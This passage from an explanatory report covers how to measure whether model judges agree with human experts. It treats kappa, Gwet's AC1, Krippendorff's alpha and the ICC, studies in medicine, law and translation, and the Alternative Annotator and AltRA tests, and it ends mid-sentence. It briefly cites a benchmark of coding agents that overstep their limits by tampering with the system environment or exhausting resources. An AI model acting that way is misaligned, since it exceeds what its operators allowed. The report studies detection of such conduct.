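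The low value is still informative, because each rater failed ten answers in the lopsided set and only two of those were the same. Anyone who used these verdicts to find bad answers would mostly be relying on one person's opinion.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash as the judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file reading, but −0.01 on tampering with the system environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to how rare these violations are. Their rarity pushes chance agreement close to 1, so a few disagreements can reduce kappa to about zero.

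That arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that the judge is reliable. Suppose the annotators flag two runs out of 100 and the judge flags two different ones. They agree on 96% of runs, but kappa is −0.02 and the judge has missed every violation the annotators found. To rule this out, we would need to know how many runs the judge and the annotators both flagged.

### Gwet's coefficient

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed the AC1 coefficient to avoid such low values. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the two raters pass. Gwet reasoned that raters are certain about some items and guess at random only on the rest, and that an even mix of verdicts suggests more guessing.

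For the lopsided set, 2π(1 − π) is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. For the mixed set, AC1 is 0.68, the same as kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of the cases. Some work on model judges uses it, including *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which leaves out kappa because its validation sets were deliberately lopsided.

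Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters would disagree. At a given percentage agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the verdicts become more lopsided, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In their example, two raters each rate 90% of items positive and never both rate the same item negative. They agree on 80% of the items, the minimum possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

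The objection is strong when a judge is meant to catch rare failures. The judge that missed both violations in 100 runs would have an AC1 of 0.96. It is simpler to report the full table of verdicts, or to calculate agreement separately for passes and fails. In the lopsided set, the raters agree on 91% of their passes but only 20% of their fails. In the mixed set, both figures are 84%.

### Scores on a scale

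Ordinary kappa treats scores of 3 and 4 out of ten as no closer than scores of 3 and 10. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives partial credit for scores that are close. The credit usually falls in proportion to the distance between the two scores or to the square of that distance.

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) used weights to analyse the diagnoses of two neurologists, who had classified 149 patients in Winnipeg as having certain, probable, possible or unlikely multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis for 43% of the patients, a kappa of 0.21. If "certain" and "probable" count as agreement, kappa rises to 0.33. Because the choice of weights changes kappa, researchers should make it before they see the ratings.

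Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn from the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is the squared distance between them.

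Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers rate 12 items, with seven of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are unordered categories, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are numbers, so a reported alpha means little unless the researchers say which version they used. Lopsided categories also affect alpha, which is 0.12 for one of the two sets of 100 answers and 0.68 for the other.

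The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters or random error. The absolute-agreement version counts differences in how strict raters are overall as error, while the consistency version ignores them.

An ICC can also describe the reliability of either a single rater or the average of several. If the ICC for single raters is 0.5, the ICC for the average of nine is 9 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 0.90. A panel's average can therefore be very reliable even when its members often disagree with each other.

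| Statistic | Raters | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two | Categories, with no correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories, such as pass and fail |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories, such as marks from 1 to 5 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Categories, ranks or numbers |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores |

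### Cut-offs

Many papers describe their kappa using labels from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis diagnoses they analyzed.

The usual cut-offs for alpha come from content analysis, in which researchers code newspapers, broadcasts and other material. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs are much stricter than those of Landis and Koch, who would call a value of 0.65 "substantial". Under Krippendorff's rule, 0.65 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

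Neither set of cut-offs was calculated from the harm that disagreement causes. The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings. A judge that suggests which essays a teacher should reread doesn't need to be as accurate as one that decides which medical answers reach patients.

The labels also depend on the choice of statistic. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke argue against applying the labels to AC1, because its values tend to be higher than kappa's.

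### Why correlation is not agreement

As an earlier example showed, a judge that scores every answer one point too high can still correlate perfectly with an expert. The next table shows how such errors affect other measures. An expert gives each of four answers a score out of 10. One judge scores every answer one point higher than the expert, and another scores every answer two points higher. The pass mark is 6.

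| Rater | Scores | Correlation with expert | Exact matches | Alpha | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4, 5, 6, 7 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Judge that adds one point | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Judge that adds two points | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.22 | 4 |

The more generous judge passes every answer. The correlation and the consistency version of the ICC are both 1 for each judge, but the absolute-agreement version is 0.77 for one judge and 0.45 for the other.

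A constant error is easy to subtract once an evaluator knows about it, but a judge that also ranks answers in the wrong order is harder to correct. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with the average scores of nine people. Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen nearly 10. Subtracting those amounts would correct the averages, but both models would still rank the answers badly, because their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores.

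### Agreement across repeated runs

A judge can score the same answer consistently and still disagree with other raters. Tiwari ran each judge three times on every answer, and Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them, even though it agreed poorly with the human raters.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, measured both the consistency of a judge of AI-written literature surveys and its agreement with human experts. The judge's repeated scores had a standard deviation of only 0.24% of their average, but its kappa with the experts was 0.65, compared with 0.70 between the experts.

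People often disagree with their own earlier ratings. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again shortly afterwards. It also cites work that found ratings in the middle of a scale were the least stable. A judge can't be sure of matching an expert's score for a borderline answer if the expert would score it differently the next day.

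### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any judge can match them. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a company testing whether a language model can spot comments that break its rules. The model matches the majority vote of a human panel 80% of the time. To judge whether that is too low, the company needs to know how often individual panel members match the majority, since they don't always do so either.

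Suppose three experts mark 100 answers as pass or fail. All three agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30, with each expert outvoted ten times. A judge matches 65 of the unanimous verdicts and matches the majority on 20 of the splits.

| Compared with | Judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of the three experts | 85% | 90% |
| Individual experts, on average | 82% | 80% |

The experts' 90% agreement with the majority is inflated because each expert's own vote helps decide the majority. The judge agrees with individual experts slightly more often than they agree with each other. But comparing the judge's 85% agreement with the majority to the experts' 80% agreement with each other would be unfair, because a majority verdict is usually easier to match than one person's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' alpha was 0.08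 higher on average when the reference was the majority vote of three people instead of individual people.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) makes this kind of uneven comparison in a study of persuasive arguments. Its judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, and the paper compares this with 56% agreement between pairs of people. A fairer baseline is the average share of people in the majority, which was 65%. This reduces the judge's lead from 16 percentage points to 7.

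When a question has no objective answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one person at a time and averaging the results. If the truth is available, such as a biopsy result for a suspected tumour, they recommend using it instead of human opinions.

A judge can also reach the ceiling because the ceiling is low. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between a judge and an expert on one set of labels, and 0.54 between two experts. This suggests that the labels were hard for both the judge and the experts to apply. Elangovan and colleagues note that even a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves raters unsure whether to count wolves or partly visible dogs. They advise having experts try out the guidelines independently, then revising the guidelines if agreement is low. Clearer guidelines can raise the ceiling, unless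 the experts disagree about what makes an answer good.

### When raters agree and are wrong

Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. Artstein and Poesio note that observers of an event may share a prejudice and all be wrong about what happened.

Suppose two hurried experts check 100 answers about the surgeon and the healthy appendix, and both give credit for applying informed consent whenever the phrase appears. It appears in 50 answers, but only 20 of those apply the principle, and another five answers apply it without naming it. The experts agree on every answer, so their kappa is 1, but both are wrong about 35 of the 100 answers. A judge that also gave credit whenever the phrase appeared would agree with them perfectly.

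Two careful experts might each credit 25 answers and disagree on ten borderline ones. Their kappa would be only 0.73, although their verdicts would be much closer to the truth.

Shared mistakes can inflate a judge's agreement with experts even when the experts are mostly right. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, the human labels are correct 90% of the time, so a perfect classifier matches 90% of them. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time can also match 90%, if it repeats every human mistake and adds an equal number of its own.

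Model judges can agree closely without being accurate. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three models marking 15 Thai bar exam answers had an average weighted kappa of 0.71 with one another, compared with 0.47 for three human examiners. Agreement figures alone cannot show whether the models applied the marking scheme more consistently or shared blind spots.

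## How closely do experts agree with each other and with model judges?

Good model judges often agree with individual experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. How high a standard this is depends on the task, because experts agree closely on some tasks and barely at all on others.

### Medicine

Li and colleagues reviewed healthcare studies, 13 of which reported how often a model judge agreed with experts. The rates ran from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. These are good results, but the review does not compare them with how well the experts agreed with each other. An 83% agreement rate might be as high as any expert could reach on one task and well below that on another.

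Measured agreement can change greatly depending on whether a judge is compared with any one expert or with the majority. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority on only 51%. The first test is lenient because, when experts are split on a yes-or-no question, either verdict matches at least one of them. The two tests can give different results only on items where the experts disagreed, so if both figures cover the same items, the experts must have disagreed on at least 32% of them.

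HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written criteria, has the largest set of expert verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response met a given criterion. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", physicians choosing at random in that proportion would have disagreed on about 35%. The actual physicians' kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, which is low for doctors answering a yes-or-no question.

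According to the HealthBench developers, agreement between physicians and agreement between physicians and the judge both ranged from 55% to 75%. These figures are probably scores that give equal weight to met and unmet criteria, since raw agreement was higher. *MeditronFO* (2026) makes a more exact comparison, testing Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, against each physician's verdicts and each physician against the others who had judged the same case. Gemma's macro-F1 was 0.698 (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.705) and the physicians' was 0.672. Gemma therefore agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other, but both levels of agreement were modest, since random verdicts in the same proportions would score about 0.5.

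Two judges can match physicians about equally well and still give different scores. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual judge, had a macro-F1 of 0.709, close to Gemma's. But Gemma was more lenient on the criteria written for individual questions, so *MeditronFO* does not compare its scores with published ones. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, nobody had systematically studied how HealthBench results vary with the judge.

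The same pattern appears in a wider set of medical tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The jury agreed with clinicians as well as they agreed with each other, but both figures are too low to give a dependable score for a single answer.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to people who describe delusions or hallucinations. The researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to develop seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response validates the delusion. Two people applied all seven to 64 responses, giving 448 verdicts each, and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their differences by discussion. Measured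 against the agreed verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, a Qwen model 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. The majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

Agreement differed widely between criteria, which the overall figure does not show. The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. A harmful response could easily suggest professional help and still encourage the delusion. Each value comes from only 64 responses. Without the two people's kappa with each other on each criterion, it is hard to tell whether the judges were poor at spotting embellishment or whether people also disagree about it.

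Neither rater had clinical training. The study is therefore good evidence that a judge can apply clinicians' criteria much as careful lay people do, but it does not show that clinicians would reach the same verdicts. Reese and colleagues cite a warning from Szymanski and colleagues (2025) that evaluators should keep people involved in judging when the work needs trained expertise, as in dietetics and mental health.

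### Law, science and translation

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* compared people and models under unusually equal conditions. The three examiners had official training and had written the questions and reference answers. They and the model judges marked the same 15 Thai bar exam answers out of ten, using the same marking rules and reference answers. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). The gap is smaller in weighted kappa (0.47 and 0.71) because averaging over pairs dilutes the effect of one unusual examiner.

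Most of the gap comes from three answers to one question. Each had the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law, and the marking rules do not cover that omission. One examiner scored these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two scored them between 6 and 8. On the other 12 answers, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models. On the two questions without such a dispute, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

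The study also reports the correlation between each pair of markers. The average is 0.60 between two examiners and 0.63 between an examiner and one of the three models. The strict examiner's marks correlated slightly better with the models' (0.57) than with the other two examiners' (0.52). With only 15 answers, these differences are far too small to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, which includes both no agreement and fairly good agreement. Claude had also sat the exam, and three of the 15 answers it marked were its own.

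Agreement was much closer on scientific formulas. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find equations that fit scientific data, then used judges to assess them. Five researchers with scientific training independently checked 135 items for each of three kinds of judgment, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the researchers' majority verdict on whether an equation met a list of scientific requirements, such as never giving a negative value, while pairs of researchers averaged 0.87. Weighted kappa was 0.84 for both comparisons on how much of a hidden equation a model had recovered. On whether a formula written from memory matched the published one, the judge had 0.77 and the researchers 0.76.

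Huang and colleagues conclude that all three results fall within the range of agreement between pairs of researchers. This is slightly generous to the judges, which only had to match a majority verdict. Even so, the judge's 0.82 on scientific requirements only equalled the lowest agreement between any two researchers. It is fairer to compare the judges with one researcher at a time, which gives kappas of 0.66 to 0.88. Kappas between researchers ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across the three kinds of judgment. The judges still look comparable, though perhaps not quite as good as the most consistent researchers.

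Averaging scores can also make a judge look better than it is. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three small model judges scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. Three professional linguists, each with more than ten years' experience, scored 300 of the results under the same instructions. The judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average. The paper describes this as at least as high as the linguists' agreement with each other (about 0.71).

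But the 0.78 is a correlation between two averages of three scores, while the 0.71 is between individual linguists. If three more linguists of the same kind had replaced the judges, the two averages would have had a correlation of about 0.88 (3 × 0.71 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.71)). The correlation between one judge and one linguist averaged about 0.65, compared with 0.71 between two linguists. On both comparisons, the judges agreed with the linguists almost, but not quite, as closely as linguists agreed with each other. They were still useful for the benchmark's purpose of comparing translation models over many sentences.

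### Checking answers against a reference

Model judges do well when they have a correct answer to compare with. Han, Titericz and colleagues (*Judge's Verdict*, 2025) had 54 models mark 1,994 answers to factual questions as wrong, partly right or right, with the correct answer supplied. Three people also marked each answer. They had degrees and relevant knowledge, and first had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot. Their average kappa with each other was 0.80.

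Of the 54 judges, 27 reached the human baseline. The study counts a judge as reaching it if its kappa is no more than one standard deviation below the human average of 0.801, so judges with kappas as low as 0.753 qualified. Only five had a kappa above that average. More advanced models did not reliably do better. Llama 3 70B had a kappa of 0.811, while GPT-4o (0.728) and the chat version of GPT-5 (0.720) did not qualify.

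A judge needs to know less when it has a reference answer. In the Thai study, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 when it took the exam, below the pass mark of 15. When it graded with the reference answers, its marks correlated with those of the three examiners at 0.25, 0.48 and 0.75. Reference answers do not prevent every dispute, because the examiners had the same ones when they disagreed about the missing section.

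The table lists the studies that measured agreement both among people and between people and model judges. The studies use different agreement coefficients, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Task | Human raters | Items | Among people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO* | Does a medical answer meet a criterion? | 186 physicians, usually two per item | 29,511 | 0.67 (macro-F1) | 0.70 |
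| Reese and colleagues | Is a response to psychosis safe? | Two people without clinical training | 448 | 0.80 (kappa) | 0.56–0.75, against agreed verdicts |
| *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* | Marking law exam answers | Three bar examiners | 15 | 0.60 (correlation) | 0.63 |
| Huang and colleagues | Does a formula meet scientific requirements? | Five researchers | 892 checks on 135 formulas | 0.87 (kappa) | 0.82, against the majority |
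| Burkert and colleagues | Did a translation keep the meaning? | Three professional linguists | 300 | 0.71 (correlation) | 0.65 |
| Han and colleagues | Does an answer match the reference? | Three trained graduates | 1,994 | 0.80 (kappa) | 0.75–0.81 for the best 27 of 54 |

Few of these studies had several professionals judge the same items in their own field. HealthBench did, but usually with only two per case, and the bar exam study had three examiners judge 15 answers. Reese et al. and Han et al. report kappas without confidence intervals, so it is unclear how seriously to take small differences between them.

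Agreement between human raters also depends on how much they prepared. The two raters in the psychosis study practised on three extra cases, and the researchers reworded the criteria that had caused disagreement. The raters in *Judge's Verdict* had worked examples and weekly quality reviews. Both groups had a kappa of about 0.80, though neither was made up of specialists in the way that bar examiners are. The Thai examiners had no joint practice, because the researchers wanted to measure how much disagreement is built into a benchmark that relies on one expert. The same model judge can therefore look better when compared with unprepared experts than with well-prepared non-specialists.

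### What separates easy cases from hard ones

Raters agree most when they have to check for something specific. They can see in the text whether a response recommends professional help, but to decide whether it embellishes a delusion, they have to judge where sympathy ends and encouragement begins. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast across studies. Judges that checked individual factual claims in summaries of hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 claims, while agreement on the quality of mental health counselling was 73%. On another set of counselling responses, GPT-4o's scores correlated with experts' scores at only 0.48.

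More options also make exact agreement harder. The lowest agreement in the review, 66%, came from a task where GPT-5.2 had to label a medical term as a correct match for a concept, too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. On Huang and colleagues' five-level scale for recovered equations, the judge chose the same level as the researchers for 66.7% of items and was within one level for 98.5%. Some of the low figures therefore reflect near misses, which matter less if a rough score is enough.

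Borderline cases are difficult even for experts using their ordinary professional categories. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormal cells. They found that physicians on HealthBench likewise agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagreed about those in between. This result is partly circular because they measured quality using the physicians' own verdicts, but the pattern remained, though weaker, when they left out the verdict they were trying to explain.

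Some disagreement between physicians comes from the question they are given. On HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01). Physicians can presumably agree that a response should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, but if a question leaves out the patient's age or symptoms, each may imagine a different patient. Adding the missing details could therefore raise agreement, though probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

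Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts, 81.8%, depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, for only 2.4%. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. An evaluator could not fix this disagreement by finding better graders, and a judge's average agreement is a poor predictor of how it will do on any one case.

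Some cases may be hard for model judges in particular. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. A validation study that used only ordinary examples would have missed this drop.

### Does agreement among models mean that they are right?

Model judges often agree with each other more than human experts do. In the translation study, alpha was 0.82 among the three judges and 0.69 among the linguists, and the gap was larger on the bar exam. One explanation is that models apply the instructions more consistently, without getting tired or skipping a line, and so may make fewer of the careless errors that lower human agreement. The other is that they were trained on similar data in similar ways, and so share preferences and blind spots.

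Han and colleagues offer two explanations for why four judges, which they call "super-consistent", agreed unusually closely with people. These judges might identify the correct verdict more reliably than any one person, or they might follow the majority view and miss subtleties that lead people to disagree. The study's results cannot show which explanation is right. The difference may also be too small to need explaining, since the highest kappa was 0.813 and the human average was 0.801.

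Comparing judges with individual experts helps distinguish between these explanations. Suppose two physicians each reach the correct verdict 87% of the time and err independently. On a yes-or-no question, they will agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). A judge that is right 90% of the time and also errs independently will agree with each physician 80% of the time. So a judge that applies the same standards with fewer mistakes should agree with experts more than they agree with each other. Gemma's small lead on HealthBench fits this pattern.

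The translation results do not fit the assumption that the judges and linguists were all estimating the same thing with independent errors. If they had been, the correlation between a judge and a linguist should have been about 0.77, the square root of 0.71 (the correlation between two linguists) × 0.83 (the average correlation between two judges). It was only about 0.65, so the judges must have had something in common that the linguists did not share. That could be a blind spot or close attention to lost nuances that the linguists thought unimportant, and the correlations cannot show which.

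Model judges do not always agree with each other more than human raters do. In the psychosis study, kappa between pairs of model judges ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, below the 0.80 between the two human raters. The raters had practised together and the judges had not, which may explain some of the difference.

The bar exam is the clearest case of models converging on one side of a real dispute. The researchers had 26 models mark the three contested answers. Twenty-two of them, including large and small models from several companies, gave average marks of 5 or more, close to the two lenient examiners. Three fell between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came near the strict examiner, and only on two of the three answers.

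This is reassuring if the majority reading, held by two of the three qualified examiners, is correct. But models can reach the majority's mark for a poor reason. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the contested answers 7.5 to 8 because their conclusions were right, even though its comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. Across all 15 answers, its marks had a correlation of −0.21 with those of one of the lenient examiners it seemed to agree with.

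Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners' average would favour the majority reading, because two of the three marks in that average come from examiners who marked leniently. A panel of judges chosen this way could agree almost completely on the contested answers, and its scores would not show that a trained examiner had given those answers 1 or 2 out of ten.

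## What would show that a model judge can stand in for expert raters?

A model judge can stand in for an expert if replacing that expert's ratings with the judge's would do little or no harm to the results. Testing this requires several experts and the judge to rate the same answers independently. Few studies do this thoroughly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies; 13 used no human expert to check the judge, and 21 used one to four.

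### Designing the study

Researchers first decide what the ratings should measure. "Quality" is too broad, because a judge can be good at one part of a task and poor at another. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found that models rated the colours of skin lesions about as well as people did but struggled with their shapes. In the case of the surgeon who wants to remove a healthy appendix, a suitable question is whether an answer applies the patient's consent to the second procedure.

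The study should also test the verdict the evaluator will use. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that when a system combines several decisions into one label, the label can be wrong even when most of the decisions are right. For example, a judge that marks each of four criteria correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 66% of the time.

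The raters need enough expertise to assess the quality being judged. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible, and warn that researchers could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak raters. A study should therefore describe its raters' expertise and training, and report how well they agreed with each other.

The experts then practise on answers that are not in the study, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines. If they practised on the study's own answers, their later agreement would partly reflect those discussions. Researchers should likewise adjust the judge on one set of data and test it on another. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building judges rarely keep the two sets apart.

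At least three experts should rate every answer. If only two do and the judge agrees with one, nobody can tell which expert had the unusual opinion. The experts should work alone, using the same instructions as the judge. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the raters used the judge's exact prompt and didn't see each other's labels or the judge's. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also hid which model had produced each output.

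It helps if each expert rates all the answers to a given question, because a strict expert is then equally strict with every model. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this on machine translations. For English to German, this method roughly doubled the chance that a repeated study would confirm the original ranking.

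Researchers should save each rater's first ratings before any discussion. Discussion may produce a better reference answer, but it removes the disagreement that the judge has to be compared with. The rule for combining ratings also affects how well the judge scores. *Tiny Moves* counted an error as present only if both of its raters had flagged it, so a judge that flagged an error only one of them had flagged would count as wrong.

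Finally, the results need a margin of error that reflects the number of answers being judged. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of research reports, and the judge matched 68% of their individual verdicts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 54%, little better than chance, to 80%, which is quite good. Adding more experts would not have narrowed it much, because there were only ten pairs.

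### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test to turn such ratings into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose three surgeons, A, B and C, rate the same 100 answers. For each answer, the test checks whether A or the judge agreed more closely with B and C. Say the judge did better on 12 answers, A did better on 20, and they tied on 68. Ties count for both, so the judge did at least as well as A on 80% of the answers, and A did at least as well as the judge on 88%.

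The judge is eight percentage points behind A, but it can still win. Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test only requires its shortfall to be clearly smaller than an allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points for experts, 15 for trained non-specialists and 10 for crowd workers. The judge wins against A with an allowance of 20 points (p = 0.02) but not with 10 (p = 0.36). The researchers then repeat the comparison for B and C and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

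The choice of allowance can decide the result. On the ten datasets in the study, almost every model passed when the allowance was above 30 points, and almost every model failed when it was below five. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, but mistakes often matter most in expert work. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers justify them, and the harm from a wrong verdict would be a good reason to choose a smaller one. Researchers should choose the allowance before they see the ratings.

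At least one of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on each of nine datasets. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, the benchmark that first made model judges popular. This may be partly because each MT-Bench item had only about two raters.

A judge can also pass without judging well when one rating is very common. In a set of summaries, people gave 89% the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B passed on consistency because it gave the top score about as often, although its scores across all the qualities correlated only 0.12 with people's. A judge that gave every summary the top score would match people just as easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare ratings.

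### AltRA-Test

The original test needs the same people to rate all the answers, which is hard to arrange when experts have little time. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test needs at least three human ratings per answer, but the ratings can come from different people. It works as follows:

1. Draw answers at random until there are as many as in the original set, returning each one after drawing it, so that some appear more than once.
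2. For each drawn answer, pick three of its human ratings at random.
3. Make a copy of these ratings in which the judge's rating replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human ratings and for the mixed ratings.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, then add a margin.
6. Repeat many times (300 in the study). The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

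The margin is the loss of agreement that the researchers will accept:

margin = c × (3 ÷ number of raters in the panel) × (1 − human alpha)

Omar and colleagues recommend setting the constant c, the largest tolerable proportional increase in disagreement, to 0.1. With a human alpha of 0.60 and three raters, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The mixed alpha can therefore fall to 0.56, which raises disagreement by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44. If the mixed alpha averaged 0.57 but fell by more than the margin in 15% of the repeats, the judge would fail because there would be too little evidence that the drop stays within the margin. With six raters the margin would be 0.02, because replacing one rating in six has about half the effect of replacing one in three.

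The researchers tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge used whichever prompt worked best for it, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of up to five prompts also selects for lucky results. An evaluator who chooses a prompt this way should test it again on new answers.

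The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed the test on restaurant-review sentiment, but none passed on the persuasion or loneliness datasets. On the loneliness dataset, agreement among the human raters (alpha) was 0.90, and replacing one human rating with the best judge's lowered it to 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on eight of 17. A judge's good record on other tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will pass on a new one.

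One image dataset also had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the test had picked accurate judges. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

About 100 answers were often enough. Among judges that passed the test with 300 answers, the typical judge needed 111. In simulations with 100 answers, 88% of the judges that were truly better than the human raters passed, and fewer than 5% of those that were worse did. Those simulations had six human ratings per answer and four possible labels, so a study with three ratings per answer and a yes-or-no question would need more answers.

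A judge that passes the test did about as well as the people in the study, however good or bad their ratings were. If those people barely agree with each other, passing means little. A judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement among the human raters (alpha) fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is high enough to rule out guesswork but far too low to justify trusting a single expert's ratings.

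The result also applies to replacing one rater. An evaluator who replaces all three experts with one judge loses the benefit of averaging several raters' scores, and running the judge three times would not restore it, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

### How many raters, and how many answers?

Adding raters makes the average rating more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts by how much:

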